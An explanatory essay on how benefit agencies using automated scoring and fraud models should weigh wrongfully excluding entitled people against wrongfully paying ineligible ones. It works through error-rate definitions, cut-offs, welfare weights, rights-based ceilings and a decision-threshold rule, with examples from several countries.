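# Weighing wrongful exclusion against wrongful inclusion in automated benefit decisions

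## The two errors in a benefit decision

Governments pay pensions, child grants, food aid and unemployment support to people who meet certain conditions, and agencies now use software for part of the work of checking whether applicants qualify. Colombia ranks households with SISBEN, a proxy means test (a formula that estimates income or consumption from visible traits such as roofing, assets and schooling). Brazil cross-checks the income that families report against other government databases, according to *Targeting Mechanisms and Exclusion Errors in Cash Transfer Programs* (2026) by the American Institutes for Research. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, though staff still make every decision, IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).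 In South Africa, the High Court found the automated vetting for the Social Relief of Distress grant unconstitutional and invalid. The government has appealed, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

An automated benefit system can make two kinds of error. Wrongful exclusion means refusing, suspending or underpaying someone who is entitled to the benefit. Wrongful inclusion means paying someone who is not entitled, or paying them too much. An agency will usually turn away more entitled people if it tightens its checks and pay more people who are not entitled if it loosens them. Choosing how strict to be therefore means judging which error is worse, even if nobody at the agency states that judgement.

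Philip Alston's 2019 survey for the UN found that governments use automation to verify identity, assess eligibility, calculate payments and detect fraud. Software can turn a person away or let one through at four points. A poverty score estimates how badly off a household is, and the agency pays households on the needy side of a cut-off. An identity check compares a fingerprint, iris or face with a stored record, and sometimes rejects the right person. Under a paperwork rule, the agency closes or refuses a case because a form, document or review is missing or late, without finding the person ineligible. A fraud flag marks a claim as suspicious, which may lead to a few questions or to a stopped payment.

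### Counting the errors

Take an invented programme with 1,000 applicants. A thorough investigation of every case would find that 200 are entitled and 800 are not. The agency has no time for that, so it uses a quicker method, with these results:

| | Paid | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled | 160 | 40 (wrongful exclusions) | 200 |
| Not entitled | 80 (wrongful inclusions) | 720 | 800 |
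| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The exclusion error rate is the share of people who should receive the benefit but do not, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. The inclusion error rate is the share of recipients who should not receive it, here 80 out of 240, or 33%. Statisticians often divide the same 80 people by everyone who is ineligible, which gives a false positive rate of 80 out of 800, or 10%. If all payments are equal, a newspaper could correctly report that a third of the money goes to the wrong people, and the agency could correctly reply that it screens out nine in ten ineligible applicants. The agency could add that 95% of its refusals are correct, since only 40 of 760 are wrong, even though it refused one in five entitled applicants.

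The inclusion error rate also depends heavily on who applies. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants were entitled, and the agency still missed 20% of them and paid 10% of the rest. It would then pay 480 entitled people and 40 others, and the inclusion error rate would drop from 33% to 8% even though the screening had not improved.

Official guidance can be wrong about this. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, gives a worked example in its *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025) with 900 eligible people assisted, 100 eligible people missed, 350 ineligible people assisted and 350 ineligible people correctly left out. Its formula divides the 350 wrongful inclusions by the 1,250 recipients and gets 28%, but its written definition describes a proportion "of the affected population", which would be 350 out of 1,700, or 21%. Dividing by the 700 ineligible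 people gives 50%. The WFP also tells country offices never to accept an error rate of 50% or more, because this would equal random selection. That is not generally true. A lottery among the 1,000 applicants above would produce an inclusion error rate of about 80%, because 80% of them are ineligible. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) puts the expected error of random selection at 80% in its data from Burkina Faso and 70% in its data from Indonesia.

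A table of applicants leaves out everyone who never applied. If another 50 entitled people had not applied to the invented programme, the exclusion error rate would be 90 out of 250, or 36%. Devereux, Masset and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the Targeting Effectiveness of Social Transfers*, argue that evaluators should usually count these people as excluded, because they often don't apply for reasons within the programme's control, such as poor information or costly enrolment. Coverage of eligible children by South Africa's Child Support Grant rose from 9% to 58% between 2000 and 2004, mainly because the government ran an enrolment campaign and simplified the application.

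### What a cut-off can and cannot do

Suppose the agency's quick method is a score from 0 to 100, where lower means poorer, and that it pays everyone who scores below 40. That cut-off produced the results above. Other cut-offs would sort the same 1,000 people differently:

| Pay everyone below | Entitled people paid | Entitled people refused | Ineligible people paid | Exclusion error rate | Inclusion error rate |
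|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 80 | 30 | 40% | 20% |
| 40 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 20% | 33% |
| 50 | 184 | 16 | 216 | 8% | 54% |

Raising the cut-off from 30 to 40 means paying 40 more entitled people and 50 more who are not entitled. Raising it again to 50 adds only 24 entitled people and another 136 who are not, nearly six for each entitled person gained. The best row depends on how much worse a wrongful exclusion is than a wrongful inclusion, and a short formula can turn that ratio into a cut-off.

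No cutoff in the table eliminates both errors, because entitled and ineligible people can have the same score. The 24 and the 136 all score between 40 and 50, so moving the cutoff cannot separate them. To tell them apart, the agency needs more information, such as a wage record, a home visit, or the answer to another question on the form.

*A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* isolates the effect of information by selecting exactly as many households as are poor. Every poor household missed then leaves a place for one that is not poor, so the two error rates are equal and neither can be lowered by raising the other. A model trained on communities' own choices of who was poor had a lower error rate than a standard proxy means test, by 12 to 16 percentage points in Burkina Faso and about four in Indonesia. The model's error rate also fell with more data, from 53% with the smallest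 sample to 41% with the largest in Burkina Faso, and from 36% to 26% in Indonesia. In *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), Gonzales Martinez and Cooray also report that adding information about neighbouring districts cut exclusion errors in Indonesian survey data from 28% to 20%. A lower exclusion rate should be read alongside the inclusion rate, though, because an agency can always reduce exclusion by loosening its cut-off.

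Real programmes sometimes come close to the fixed-places case. *Assessing the performance of targeting mechanisms* (Essama-Nssah, 2018) gives household counts for PROGRESA, a Mexican cash transfer programme with 12,521 eligible households and 12,519 participants. The programme missed 3,312 eligible households and included 3,310 ineligible ones, so both error rates were 26.4%. According to the World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (2022), when the budget covers fewer people than are poor, each person wrongly included takes money that could have gone to someone in the target group, so reducing inclusion errors is a way to reduce exclusion errors. This holds only if the agency spends what it saves on the people it left out. Where everyone who qualifies has a right to be paid, nobody is waiting for a place that the savings could fund, so stricter checks only lead to more refusals.

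Better information also costs money, and widening the programme may reach more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two. They measure the share of the worst-off group that an agency reaches, which is one minus the exclusion error rate, and define a prediction-access ratio:

ratio = (gain in that share from screening slightly more people) ÷ (gain from a slightly better prediction)

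In the mathematical model, screening more people gains at least as much as an equal step in accuracy, before costs, whenever the prediction explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in people's outcomes and the agency can screen no more people than the worst-off group contains. Records of several hundred thousand German jobseekers showed the same general pattern. But this measure of gain assigns no harm to selecting someone who is not in need. That is reasonable when selection leads to a closer look at a jobseeker's case, and much less so when it leads to a monthly payment, because every wrongful inclusion then uses up money.

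### Two meanings of "false positive"

A false positive is a wrong "yes", so its meaning depends on the question. In poverty scoring, the question is whether a household is poor. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray use the term for a household that the formula wrongly classes as poor, which is a wrongful inclusion. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, uses it the same way. In fraud detection, the question is whether a claim is suspicious, so a false positive is an honest claimant flagged as suspicious.

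The name of the exclusion error rate also depends on the system. For a poverty score, it is the false negative rate. For a fraud flag that stops payment, it is the false positive rate, which is the share of honest claimants the flag cuts off. An official who announces a lower false positive rate may mean that fewer honest people lose their money, or that the agency has tightened a poverty score and more of them will lose it.

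Amsterdam's attempt to build a fraud model shows how the choice of denominator can change which group seems worse off. The model gave each welfare application a risk score and sent those above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Lighthouse Reports analysed the results for the original version of the model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Of the applicants the model flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly, so Dutch applicants seem worse off by this measure. But among applicants who gave no cause for investigation, the model flagged 25.9% of the Dutch and 43.9% of the non-Dutch, and these are the relevant figures for an honest applicant who wants to know the risk of an investigation. The city chose a third measure, wrongful flags as a share of all applicants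 in the group, which came to 13.7% for the Dutch and 17.7% for the non-Dutch.

### What counts as the right decision

All these counts depend on knowing who ought to be paid. An evaluator can compare a decision with the legal rule, the policy's aim, or verified need (what a direct check of the household finds). These standards can give different answers for the same family.

Whether a refusal is an error depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose the law defines eligibility as scoring below 40 on the formula, and a poor household scores 41. The refusal is correct by the legal standard, as is any other decision that follows the formula. If the programme exists to support households below the poverty line, the refusal is a wrongful exclusion by the standard of the policy's aim. By the standard of verified need, the refusal could be right or wrong, because an assessor who visits might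 find empty cupboards or learn that a son abroad sends money every month.

The WFP calls a mismatch between the rule and actual need a design error, and a failure to apply the rule an implementation error. Devereux and colleagues use an imagined country to show how much the two can differ. Everyone over 60 there has a right to a pension, no one over 60 is poor, and some younger people are. If the state pays everyone over 60 and nobody else, it makes no errors by its own rule, but its exclusion and inclusion error rates are both 100% when measured against poverty.

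Programme size further complicates the comparison. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* imagines ten people, four of them poor, and a budget that covers only the poorest two. If a scheme pays the other two poor people instead, it has 50% exclusion error and no inclusion error against the poverty line, the same as a scheme that pays the right two. Measured against the poorest two, however, its exclusion and inclusion errors are both 100%. The book concludes that evaluators should use the programme's own eligibility threshold. This is fair to the screening staff, who cannot reach four people with money for two, but it takes the threshold for granted, and a refused family may object to the threshold itself. Devereux and colleagues would measure errors against the eligibility rule first and then separately against poverty, which seems sounder.

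Even when need is checked directly, error rates remain open to dispute because need can be measured in several ways. *AllotNet* (2026), which tests a model for allocating humanitarian aid, ranked households in 2019 data from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh and selected the top 15%, about 500 households. One food-security classification put 105 households in need, which made 88% of the selection inclusion errors. When need was defined as a low food consumption score, 538 households were in need and the inclusion error rate for the same selection fell to 48%. Timing also matters, because a family that loses its income a few days before a survey will appear in the data as an exclusion error even though nobody wrongly judged it ineligible.

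With fraud flags, the evaluator often has only a caseworker's decision to check them against. The DWP uses a model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when a member of staff then refuses the payment. Staff do not see the risk rating or learn that the model made the referral, so the score cannot sway them. They can still make mistakes, and when they refuse an honest claimant, the department's figures count that wrongful exclusion as a correct referral.

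## Valuing each error

The error ratio, written k, is the number of wrongful inclusions that would together be as bad as one wrongful exclusion. When the invented programme raised its cut-off from 40 to 50, it paid 24 more entitled people and 136 more who were not entitled. That change is worth making only if k is above 136 ÷ 24, or about 5.7. An official who thinks the two errors equally bad would reject it. The data cannot show which value of k is right. Mkandawire (2005), in *Targeting and Universalism in Poverty Reduction*, points out that who counts as needy and how much weight each cost and benefit gets still depend on value judgements, though the debate may sound technical.

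### Arguments for avoiding exclusion first

Cornia and Stewart (1993), in *Two errors of targeting*, gave the two errors names that suggest a ranking. An F-mistake is a failure of the programme's main purpose, because it leaves out some of the poor, while an E-mistake is excess coverage, which benefits people who are not poor. In their UNICEF version, Cornia and Stewart studied food programmes in Egypt, India, Jamaica, Mexico, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Zambia. They looked for the right balance between the two mistakes and concluded that universal programmes do better than precisely targeted ones in most cases.

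A universal programme makes an E-mistake (including someone who is not poor) for every better-off person it covers, so favouring one puts a good deal more weight on F-mistakes (excluding someone who is poor). Suppose that opening a food subsidy to everyone would reach another 30 poor families and 120 better-off ones. Anyone who supports the change on these grounds is using a k of at least 4, meaning that they treat each F-mistake as at least four times as bad as each E-mistake. This is easy to defend for food, because the meals a child misses this year can't be made up next year, while a government can use taxes to recover part of what it gives to better-off families.

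Later evidence on targeting is mixed. In *Targeting Outcomes Redux*, Coady, Grosh and Hoddinott compared 111 anti-poverty programmes in 47 countries. The median programme gave its target group 25% more than an equal split across the population would have, but more than a quarter of the programmes gave the target group less than an equal split. Dutrey's *Successful Targeting?* (2007) reports that six of the ten worst performers in this line of research were food subsidies, which makes broad food programmes harder to defend.

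However, the measure behind these comparisons can rise when a scheme excludes poor people. Dutrey imagines 20 people, eight of them poor, and a budget of 1,000. An equal split gives everyone 50. A targeted scheme that gets 680 to the poor and reaches all eight gives them 85 each, which is 1.7 times the equal share, so its "targeting efficiency" is 1.7. If the scheme misses four of the eight, the other four share the same 680 and get 170 each, and the score doubles to 3.4 even though the poor as a group receive no more money.

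In 1985, the political philosopher Robert Goodin made a more general argument about the same trade-off. He developed a criterion for balancing the two errors and concluded, against political instinct, that when times are hard and demands on the welfare budget are heavy, administrators should lean towards generosity instead of clamping down.

A recession may be a reason to refuse fewer ambiguous applications, because it can change who applies. Suppose a fifth of all applicants send in ambiguous paperwork, whether or not they are entitled. If 200 of 1,000 applicants are entitled, 40 of the 200 ambiguous files belong to entitled people, and an agency that refuses all 200 will be right four times out of five. If a recession raises the number of entitled applicants to 600 of the 1,000, 120 of the ambiguous files belong to entitled people, and the agency will be wrong three times out of five. Each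 wrongful exclusion also does more harm in a recession, because people who are refused have fewer ways to earn money. The argument is weaker if the recession also brings in many applicants who do not qualify, or if the budget is fixed and each wrongful payment takes a place from someone in need.

### Weighting money by need

Economists have a standard reason for treating wrongful exclusion as worse. An extra $100 matters more to a family that is short of food than to one that is comfortable, which they call diminishing marginal utility. A common way to put numbers on it is to give each household a welfare weight, which states how much one more unit of money counts when it goes to that household:

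weight = (poverty line ÷ household's consumption)^ρ

The exponent ρ (rho) is called inequality aversion. When ρ is 0, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. When ρ is 2, a dollar given to one household counts four times as much as a dollar given to a household that consumes twice as much, because 2 squared is 4.

| Household's consumption | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
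| Half the poverty line | 1 | 1.62 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% of the line | 1 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| At the line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110% of the line | 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Twice the line | 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

To turn these weights into an error ratio, the agency also has to decide what public money is worth, since a refusal saves money and a wrongful payment still benefits the person who receives it. Suppose a dollar in the treasury has a weight of 1 and ρ = 2. If the agency wrongly refuses $100 to a household at half the poverty line, the household loses 400 units of value and the treasury keeps 100, a net loss of 300. If it wrongly pays $100 to a household at twice the line, the treasury loses 100 and the household gains 25, a net loss of 75. One wrongful exclusion is then as bad as four wrongful inclusions. For the same two households, the ratio is 2 with ρ = 1 and about 1.6 with ρ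 = 0.7.

The ratio also depends on which households the system gets wrong. At ρ = 2, refusing a household at 90% of the line and paying one at 110% cause net losses of about 23 and 17, so k is about 1.4 and neither error does much damage. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* makes this point with centiles. In a programme for the poorest 20%, confusing someone in the 19th centile with someone in the 21st is a common but minor mistake. A plain count of errors gives it the same weight as confusing someone in the 5th with someone in the 60th, which is much rarer and much more serious.

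Skoufias and Coady found that the way errors are valued makes a large difference in practice. *Are the welfare losses from imperfect targeting important?* compared ways of choosing poor households using less exact measures than consumption, the usual one. Counts of the poor people missed and the money paid to people who weren't poor always suggested substantial losses. Standard welfare weights suggested much smaller losses, which could have been zero for the better substitutes, because most of the errors were close to the poverty line. This result is reassuring about the money, but it doesn't capture the harm to a household near the line that loses its home after a refusal, because the weights value a payment only by how much the household normally consumes.

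Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, applied welfare weights to proxy means tests built from surveys of 11,280 households in Malawi and about 4,000 in Tanzania. They trained each formula on 80% of the households and tested it on the rest. They then simulated a budget just large enough to give every poor household one unit of money, and split it equally among the households that the formula classed as poor. They measured the welfare loss as the gap between this result and that of perfect selection, at various levels of inequality aversion.

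The formulas classified about 80% of households correctly in Malawi and 75% in Tanzania. Dietrich and colleagues report exclusion errors of 7% in Malawi and 11% in Tanzania, and inclusion errors of 13% and 15%. These figures fit the stated accuracy only if they are shares of all households. Since 65% of the Malawian households and 41% of the Tanzanian ones were poor, the formulas excluded roughly 11% of poor households in Malawi and 27% in Tanzania. Of the households the formulas selected, roughly 18% in Malawi and 33% in Tanzania were not poor.

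In Malawi, a machine-learning model classified slightly more households correctly than a simple linear formula but caused a larger welfare loss, mainly because of the size of the payments. When a method classes too many households as poor, the fixed budget has to cover more people, so the poorest get less.

The Tanzanian data produced a similar result because interviewers had measured consumption in different ways. Some households kept diaries and others answered from memory, which tends to leave things out. A formula trained on the remembered figures classified 53% of the test households as poor, compared with 39% for one trained on diaries. The first formula wrongly excluded fewer poor households, but its welfare loss was up to five percentage points larger. In Malawi, a formula trained on data from the hungry season also did worse when applied at harvest time, by almost five points at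 an inequality aversion of 0.7.

Small households did worst because the survey underestimates consumption in large families, where the person answering often doesn't know what everyone else has eaten. The formula is fitted to these figures, so it treats large families as poorer than they are and passes over small ones that are just as poor. Using remembered consumption instead of diary records added about eight points to the welfare loss among small households and less than three among large ones.

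So a formula can exclude fewer poor people and still do more harm, at least when the total budget is fixed. This result would not apply where the law sets the amount of the benefit, because an extra recipient then costs the treasury money but doesn't shrink anyone else's payment. Dietrich and colleagues also call their estimates "at best partial", since they had to assume how much society dislikes inequality and left out other values, such as fairness.

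### The case for strictness

Someone who cares about the poor may still accept some wrongful exclusion. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* notes that under most continuous welfare functions, which value a payment more the poorer its recipient, large enough gains to the poor people who are included outweigh some exclusion. To test this, suppose each of the eight poor people in Dutrey's group of 20 starts with 100. The universal scheme raises all eight to 150. The targeted scheme that misses half of them raises four to 270 and leaves four at 100.

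With ρ = 1, welfare is the sum of the logarithms of consumption. The universal scheme raises this sum by 3.24 for the eight poor people and the targeted scheme raises it by 3.97, so the targeted scheme is better even though it excludes half the poor. With ρ = 2, welfare falls as the sum of 1 ÷ consumption rises. That sum is 0.0533 under the universal scheme and 0.0548 under the targeted one, so the universal scheme is slightly better. Two people who both want to help the poor can therefore disagree about whether to exclude four of them, purely because one is more averse to inequality.

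Reaching everyone can also leave each person with very little. In the ten-person example from *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, splitting $30 equally gives the four poor people only $12 in total and lifts none of them above the poverty line. It lowers the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, by 9%, while one of the targeted alternatives lowers it by 18%.

Taxpayers also have a claim, because the law obliges them to pay and they can reasonably expect the money to be spent as the law requires. *Targeting in Social Programs* (2006) adds that people who favour redistribution should be especially keen to find better uses for resources wasted on "bad bets", who gain little from them, and "bad apples", whose misconduct makes them poor candidates for help. The book claims that many of these people pretend such cases hardly exist. Neither category is quite the same as wrongful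 inclusion, though. For example, a patient who gains little from an expensive treatment may be fully entitled to it.

Analysts can account for the claim of taxpayers by placing a higher value on public money. Suppose raising $100 costs taxpayers the equivalent of $130, because taxes discourage work or fall partly on poor people. At ρ = 2, the net loss from the wrongful exclusion then drops from 300 to 270, and the net loss from the wrongful inclusion rises from 75 to 105. The error ratio falls from 4 to about 2.6, so wrongful exclusion is still the worse error in this example.

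The argument from deterrence could lower the ratio further. *Re-moralising the Welfare State* (Saunders 2015) describes a common defence of generous welfare, that a few people claiming when they should be working is "a price worth paying". But paying those claims may encourage more of them. If every two successful false claims encourage one more on average, each leads to a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 false payments, and k falls by half.

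The deterrence argument applies only to people who respond to the chance of getting away with a false claim. Overpaying a claimant because the agency made a mistake or the claimant misunderstood a form does not encourage others to cheat. Strict checks can even weaken deterrence if they catch many honest people, because honesty then offers less protection. An agency that uses deterrence to justify a low k should therefore have some evidence for the number of extra false claims it expects, and should count deliberate fraud separately from other overpayments.

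Critics also worry that voters will stop supporting a programme that they believe pays the wrong people. *Egalitarianism and Undeserving Poor* observes that dissatisfaction with American welfare policy was widespread among liberal intellectuals as well as conservatives. But excluding people can also reduce support for a programme. Gelbach and Pritchett built a model in which a policymaker can give money to everyone or only to the poor. If the policymaker treats the budget as fixed, full targeting looks best. But if voters set the budget, they cut it so far under full targeting that the poor end up worse off than under any other choice, and the best policy is to spend everything on the universal payment. The model covers people whom the law includes on purpose, however, and voters who accept a pension for everyone may still be angry about payments to people who lied on a form.

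### Rights and ceilings

All the arguments so far treat one wrongful exclusion as equivalent to some number of wrongful inclusions, k. If k is 5, an agency may refuse an entitled person whenever this prevents six wrongful payments. Someone who believes in a right to the benefit will object that the person is legally entitled to the money, and that preventing wrongful payments to six other people does not justify withholding it. On this stricter view, the agency should set a ceiling on wrongful exclusion, for instance 2% of entitled people, and stay below it however many wrongful inclusions that takes.

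*Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* describes a growing consensus, partly due to human rights thinking, that exclusion errors deserve greater weight. This is milder than setting a fixed limit on exclusion, because weighted errors can still be traded against each other. *Targeting error measurement*, from the refugee agency UNHCR, warns that errors can have serious consequences for people's protection, particularly when vulnerable households are left out. That is a reason to set a limit on the harm, even for someone otherwise willing to trade one kind of error against the other.

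The trouble with a ceiling on wrongful exclusions is that the only sure way to reach zero is to pay everyone. WFP's *Targeting Error Measurement* recommends realistic error thresholds because insecurity, limited access and underfunding make perfect targeting unfeasible. But setting any threshold above zero means accepting that some people will be denied what they are owed. A defender of rights can reply that a state may honour a right by taking every reasonable precaution, even if a few mistakes get through. This is plausible, but someone then has to decide which precautions are reasonable, partly on the basis of cost.

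A ceiling also implies a ratio, whether or not anyone calculates it. In the invented programme, a 10% ceiling on exclusion rules out a cut-off of 40, which excludes 20%, and allows a cut-off of 50, which excludes 8%. Moving the cut-off from 40 to 50 means accepting 5.7 wrongful inclusions for each exclusion prevented. The programme's funders will want to know this ratio, even if supporters of the ceiling say that it is a consequence of respecting the right and had no part in their reasoning.

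The ceiling gives no guidance for choosing among options that meet it. A programme that wrongly excludes 1% of entitled people already meets a 2% ceiling, so the rule gives it no reason to spend a small amount to reach 0.5%. It is sensible to use the ceiling to rule out options that exclude too many people, and then the ratio to choose among the rest.

An overall ceiling on wrongful exclusions can also hide a high error rate in one group. If 1,000 people are entitled, a 2% ceiling permits 20 wrongful exclusions. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 have a disability that makes the application hard to complete. All 20 exclusions could fall on them. The programme would then meet its ceiling while wrongly excluding 40% of that group. A ceiling meant to protect a right should therefore apply to each vulnerable group as well as to the total.

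Finally, a government can meet a ceiling on wrongful exclusions by narrowing the legal criteria for eligibility. In Sri Lanka, according to Development Asia's *Reaching the Right Households*, a fifth of the population is short of food, and nearly 40% of those people are not eligible for Aswesuma, the country's main cash benefit. Their exclusion is legally correct, so it would not count towards any ceiling. Universalism as Mkandawire describes it avoids this problem because the whole population receives the benefit as a basic right and nobody has to prove need, but it costs much more or pays each person much less.

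### What a costing must include

Whichever view an agency takes, it needs to know how each error affects people, including how long the error lasts. The comparison between $100 withheld and $100 overpaid covers only one month. At the earlier net losses of 300 and 75 a month, a wrongful refusal that lasts four months causes a loss of 1,200 and an overpayment that lasts a year causes a loss of 900, so the error ratio k is only 1.3. If the refusal lasts a year and the agency notices the overpayment after two months, the losses are 3,600 and 150, and k is 24. An agency therefore cannot estimate k to within a factor of ten unless it knows how long its errors last.

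A wrongful exclusion can leave a household in debt even after the agency corrects it. A household that loses $100 a month for four months, and borrows that amount at the start of each month at 10% monthly interest, owes about $511 by the end. If the agency then admits its mistake and pays the missing $400, its accounts will show the error as fully corrected, but the household will still owe about $111. Late fees, a lost deposit or an eviction would add to the household's losses.

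Hunger and illness are harder to value than lost money, and back pay does not undo them. A person who stops taking medicine may end up in hospital, and another part of the government may pay for the treatment. A costing should include such harms separately from the lost money, without counting any harm twice. A high welfare weight for very poor households already reflects that they would have spent the money on food, so the costing should add only the lasting damage, such as a child's poor growth or a disease that went untreated.

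Whether a mistaken refusal can be reversed depends partly on the person and partly on the agency. Someone with savings and a relative who understands the rules may suffer little more than annoyance, while someone who cannot read the letter may never appeal, which makes the error permanent. UNHCR's *Robustness and Sensitivity analysis* warns that high exclusion overloads the appeals process and brings hidden staffing costs, so handling appeals uses up some of the money an agency saves by refusing people.

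The estimate for wrongful inclusion should cover the public money lost, the cost of investigating, any further false claims and the harm done by recovery. Suppose an agency overpays a family by $100 a month for a year and then demands the $1,200 back. The public has lost little apart from the cost of collection, but the family has to repay money it spent in good faith. If the family lives just above the poverty line, the repayments may push it below, so an agency that recovers aggressively cannot treat wrongful inclusion as harmless to the people it overpays. The $1,200 should count as a loss to the public if the agency writes it off and to the family if the agency collects it, but never to both. Gentler recovery therefore shifts some of the loss from the family to the public.

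Valuing a wrongful exclusion depends largely on evidence about what would have happened if the person had kept the benefit. Comparing people who lost a benefit with people who kept it is misleading because the two groups usually differ in other ways. The economists Manasi Deshpande and Michael Mueller-Smith avoided this problem in a 2022 study of Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for disabled people with low incomes. A 1996 law required young recipients to pass a medical review under the adult rules when they turned 18. Recipients who turned 18 just after August 22, 1996 were much more likely to face a review, and so to lose the benefit, than those who turned 18 just before. The two groups were otherwise alike, so later differences between them show the effect of removal.

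Deshpande and Mueller-Smith linked benefit records to criminal records and followed these people for two decades. Removal increased criminal charges by 20%. Charges for offences that bring in money, such as theft, burglary, fraud and prostitution, rose by 60%, as did the annual likelihood of being in prison. The effect on crime persisted even as the gap in benefit receipt between the two groups narrowed. The costs of policing and prison nearly cancelled out what taxpayers had saved on benefits, which weakens the argument that strictness protects taxpayers, at least in this case.

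Many of the young people who lost the benefit in this study may not have met the adult medical test, in which case the agency applied the law correctly. The estimates therefore measure the harm of losing the benefit, and an agency cannot simply use them as the harm of a wrongful exclusion. People removed by mistake may be more severely disabled and suffer more, or they may win an appeal within months and suffer less.

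## Turning the values into a cut-off

Once an agency has chosen an error ratio, k, it can work out how sure it must be that someone is entitled before it pays them. Suppose k is 4, so a wrongful exclusion counts as four times as harmful as a wrongful inclusion. If ten applicants each have a 30% chance of being entitled, on average three of them are. Refusing all ten means three wrongful exclusions, or 12 units of harm. Paying all ten means seven wrongful inclusions, or 7 units, so the agency should pay. An agency with a k of 1 would compare 3 with 7 and refuse.

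The same comparison works for any applicant. If p is the probability that the person is entitled, refusing causes an expected harm of p × k and paying causes an expected harm of 1 − p. Paying is at least as good when

1 − p ≤ p × k

Adding p to both sides gives 1 ≤ p × (1 + k), and dividing by 1 + k gives the rule:

pay if p ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + k)

| Error ratio (k) | Pay if the probability of entitlement is at least | Best of the three score cut-offs in the invented programme |
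|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 50 |

The last column comes from the 1,000 applicants in the earlier tables. Of those who score below 30, 80% are entitled, compared with 44% between 30 and 40, 15% between 40 and 50, and under 3% above 50. With a k of 4, the agency should pay the group at 44% and refuse the group at 15%, which means a cut-off of 40. The harm totals confirm that 40 is the best of the three cut-offs, with 240 units of harm compared with 350 at 30 and 280 at 50.

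The rule comes from medicine, where doctors often have to choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively without knowing whether the patient is ill. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit the first derivation to Pauker and Kassirer in 1975 and note that Elkan derived the same threshold for machine learning in 2001. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, a teaching note for medical students, writes the threshold as C ÷ (B + C), where C is the loss from treating a healthy person and B is the loss from failing to treat an ill one. This form is useful when an agency has estimated the loss from each error separately. In the welfare-weight example, the net losses of 75 and 300 give a threshold of 75 ÷ 375, or 0.2.

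### When the rule holds

The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that among applicants to whom the model assigns a 20% chance of being entitled, about 20% are entitled. A poverty score of 40 is not a probability, so the agency has to check a sample of cases thoroughly to learn what share of people near that score are entitled.

Poor calibration changes the error ratio without anyone noticing. Suppose an agency with a k of 4 pays everyone whose estimated chance of being entitled is at least 20%. If 40% of the disabled applicants with an estimate of 20% are entitled, the agency is in effect applying a 40% cut-off to disabled applicants, which is the right cut-off for a k of 1.5. The model could still be well calibrated on average if it errs the other way for everyone else.

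Some mistakes in the estimates do no damage. If the cut-off is 20% and a person's true chance is 90%, an estimate of 60% leads to the same payment. An estimate of 19% for someone whose true chance is 21% leads to a wrong refusal, but paying and refusing were almost equally good. As Dominitz and Manski explain, a loss arises only when the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, and its size depends on how far the true probability is from the cut-off. Developers usually judge a model by the average squared gap between its predictions and the outcomes, which penalises the harmless error much more than the harmful one.

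The rule also treats all wrongful exclusions as equally bad, and all wrongful inclusions as equally bad. But in the welfare-weight example, k fell from 4 to about 1.4 when both households were close to the poverty line, which would raise the cut-off from 0.2 to about 0.42. An agency that knows the stakes differ between groups should in principle set a separate cut-off for each, but the law may forbid this, and applicants may reasonably object to different standards of proof.

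A single cut-off can perform surprisingly badly if the stakes vary a lot. Dominitz and Manski measure a policy by its maximum regret, the most it could lose in any possible state of the world compared with a decision-maker who knew the true probabilities. If two groups of equal size have best cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, a shared cut-off of 0.5 has a maximum regret of 0.4, even with perfect predictions. Ignoring the predictions and treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second lowers it to 0.1.

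Dominitz and Manski then compared prediction methods by computer for a population of four equal groups, trying 194,481 combinations of true probabilities and 6,561 sets of cut-offs. When both errors counted equally, the right model with a cut-off of 0.5 had a maximum regret of zero, given unlimited data. The same model with a cut-off of 0.9 had a maximum regret of 0.40, not much better than the 0.50 with no data. A simple linear model, which could not fit every combination, had a maximum regret of 0.34 at the formula's cut-off of 0.5 and 0.30 at a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.7. So the formula may not give the best cut-off if the model is wrong.

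These worst-case figures shrink quickly when something is known about the population. If risk can only rise from one group to the next, the linear model's maximum regret falls to 0.08. The calculations also assume that treatment leaves ill and healthy patients equally well off, which has no close parallel in a benefit payment, so the exact figures do not apply to benefit decisions. The practical advice still applies, and an agency should test its cut-off on thoroughly checked cases before relying on the formula.

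Finally, the rule only lets an agency pay or refuse, but the agency can often find out more first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and orders a test in between.

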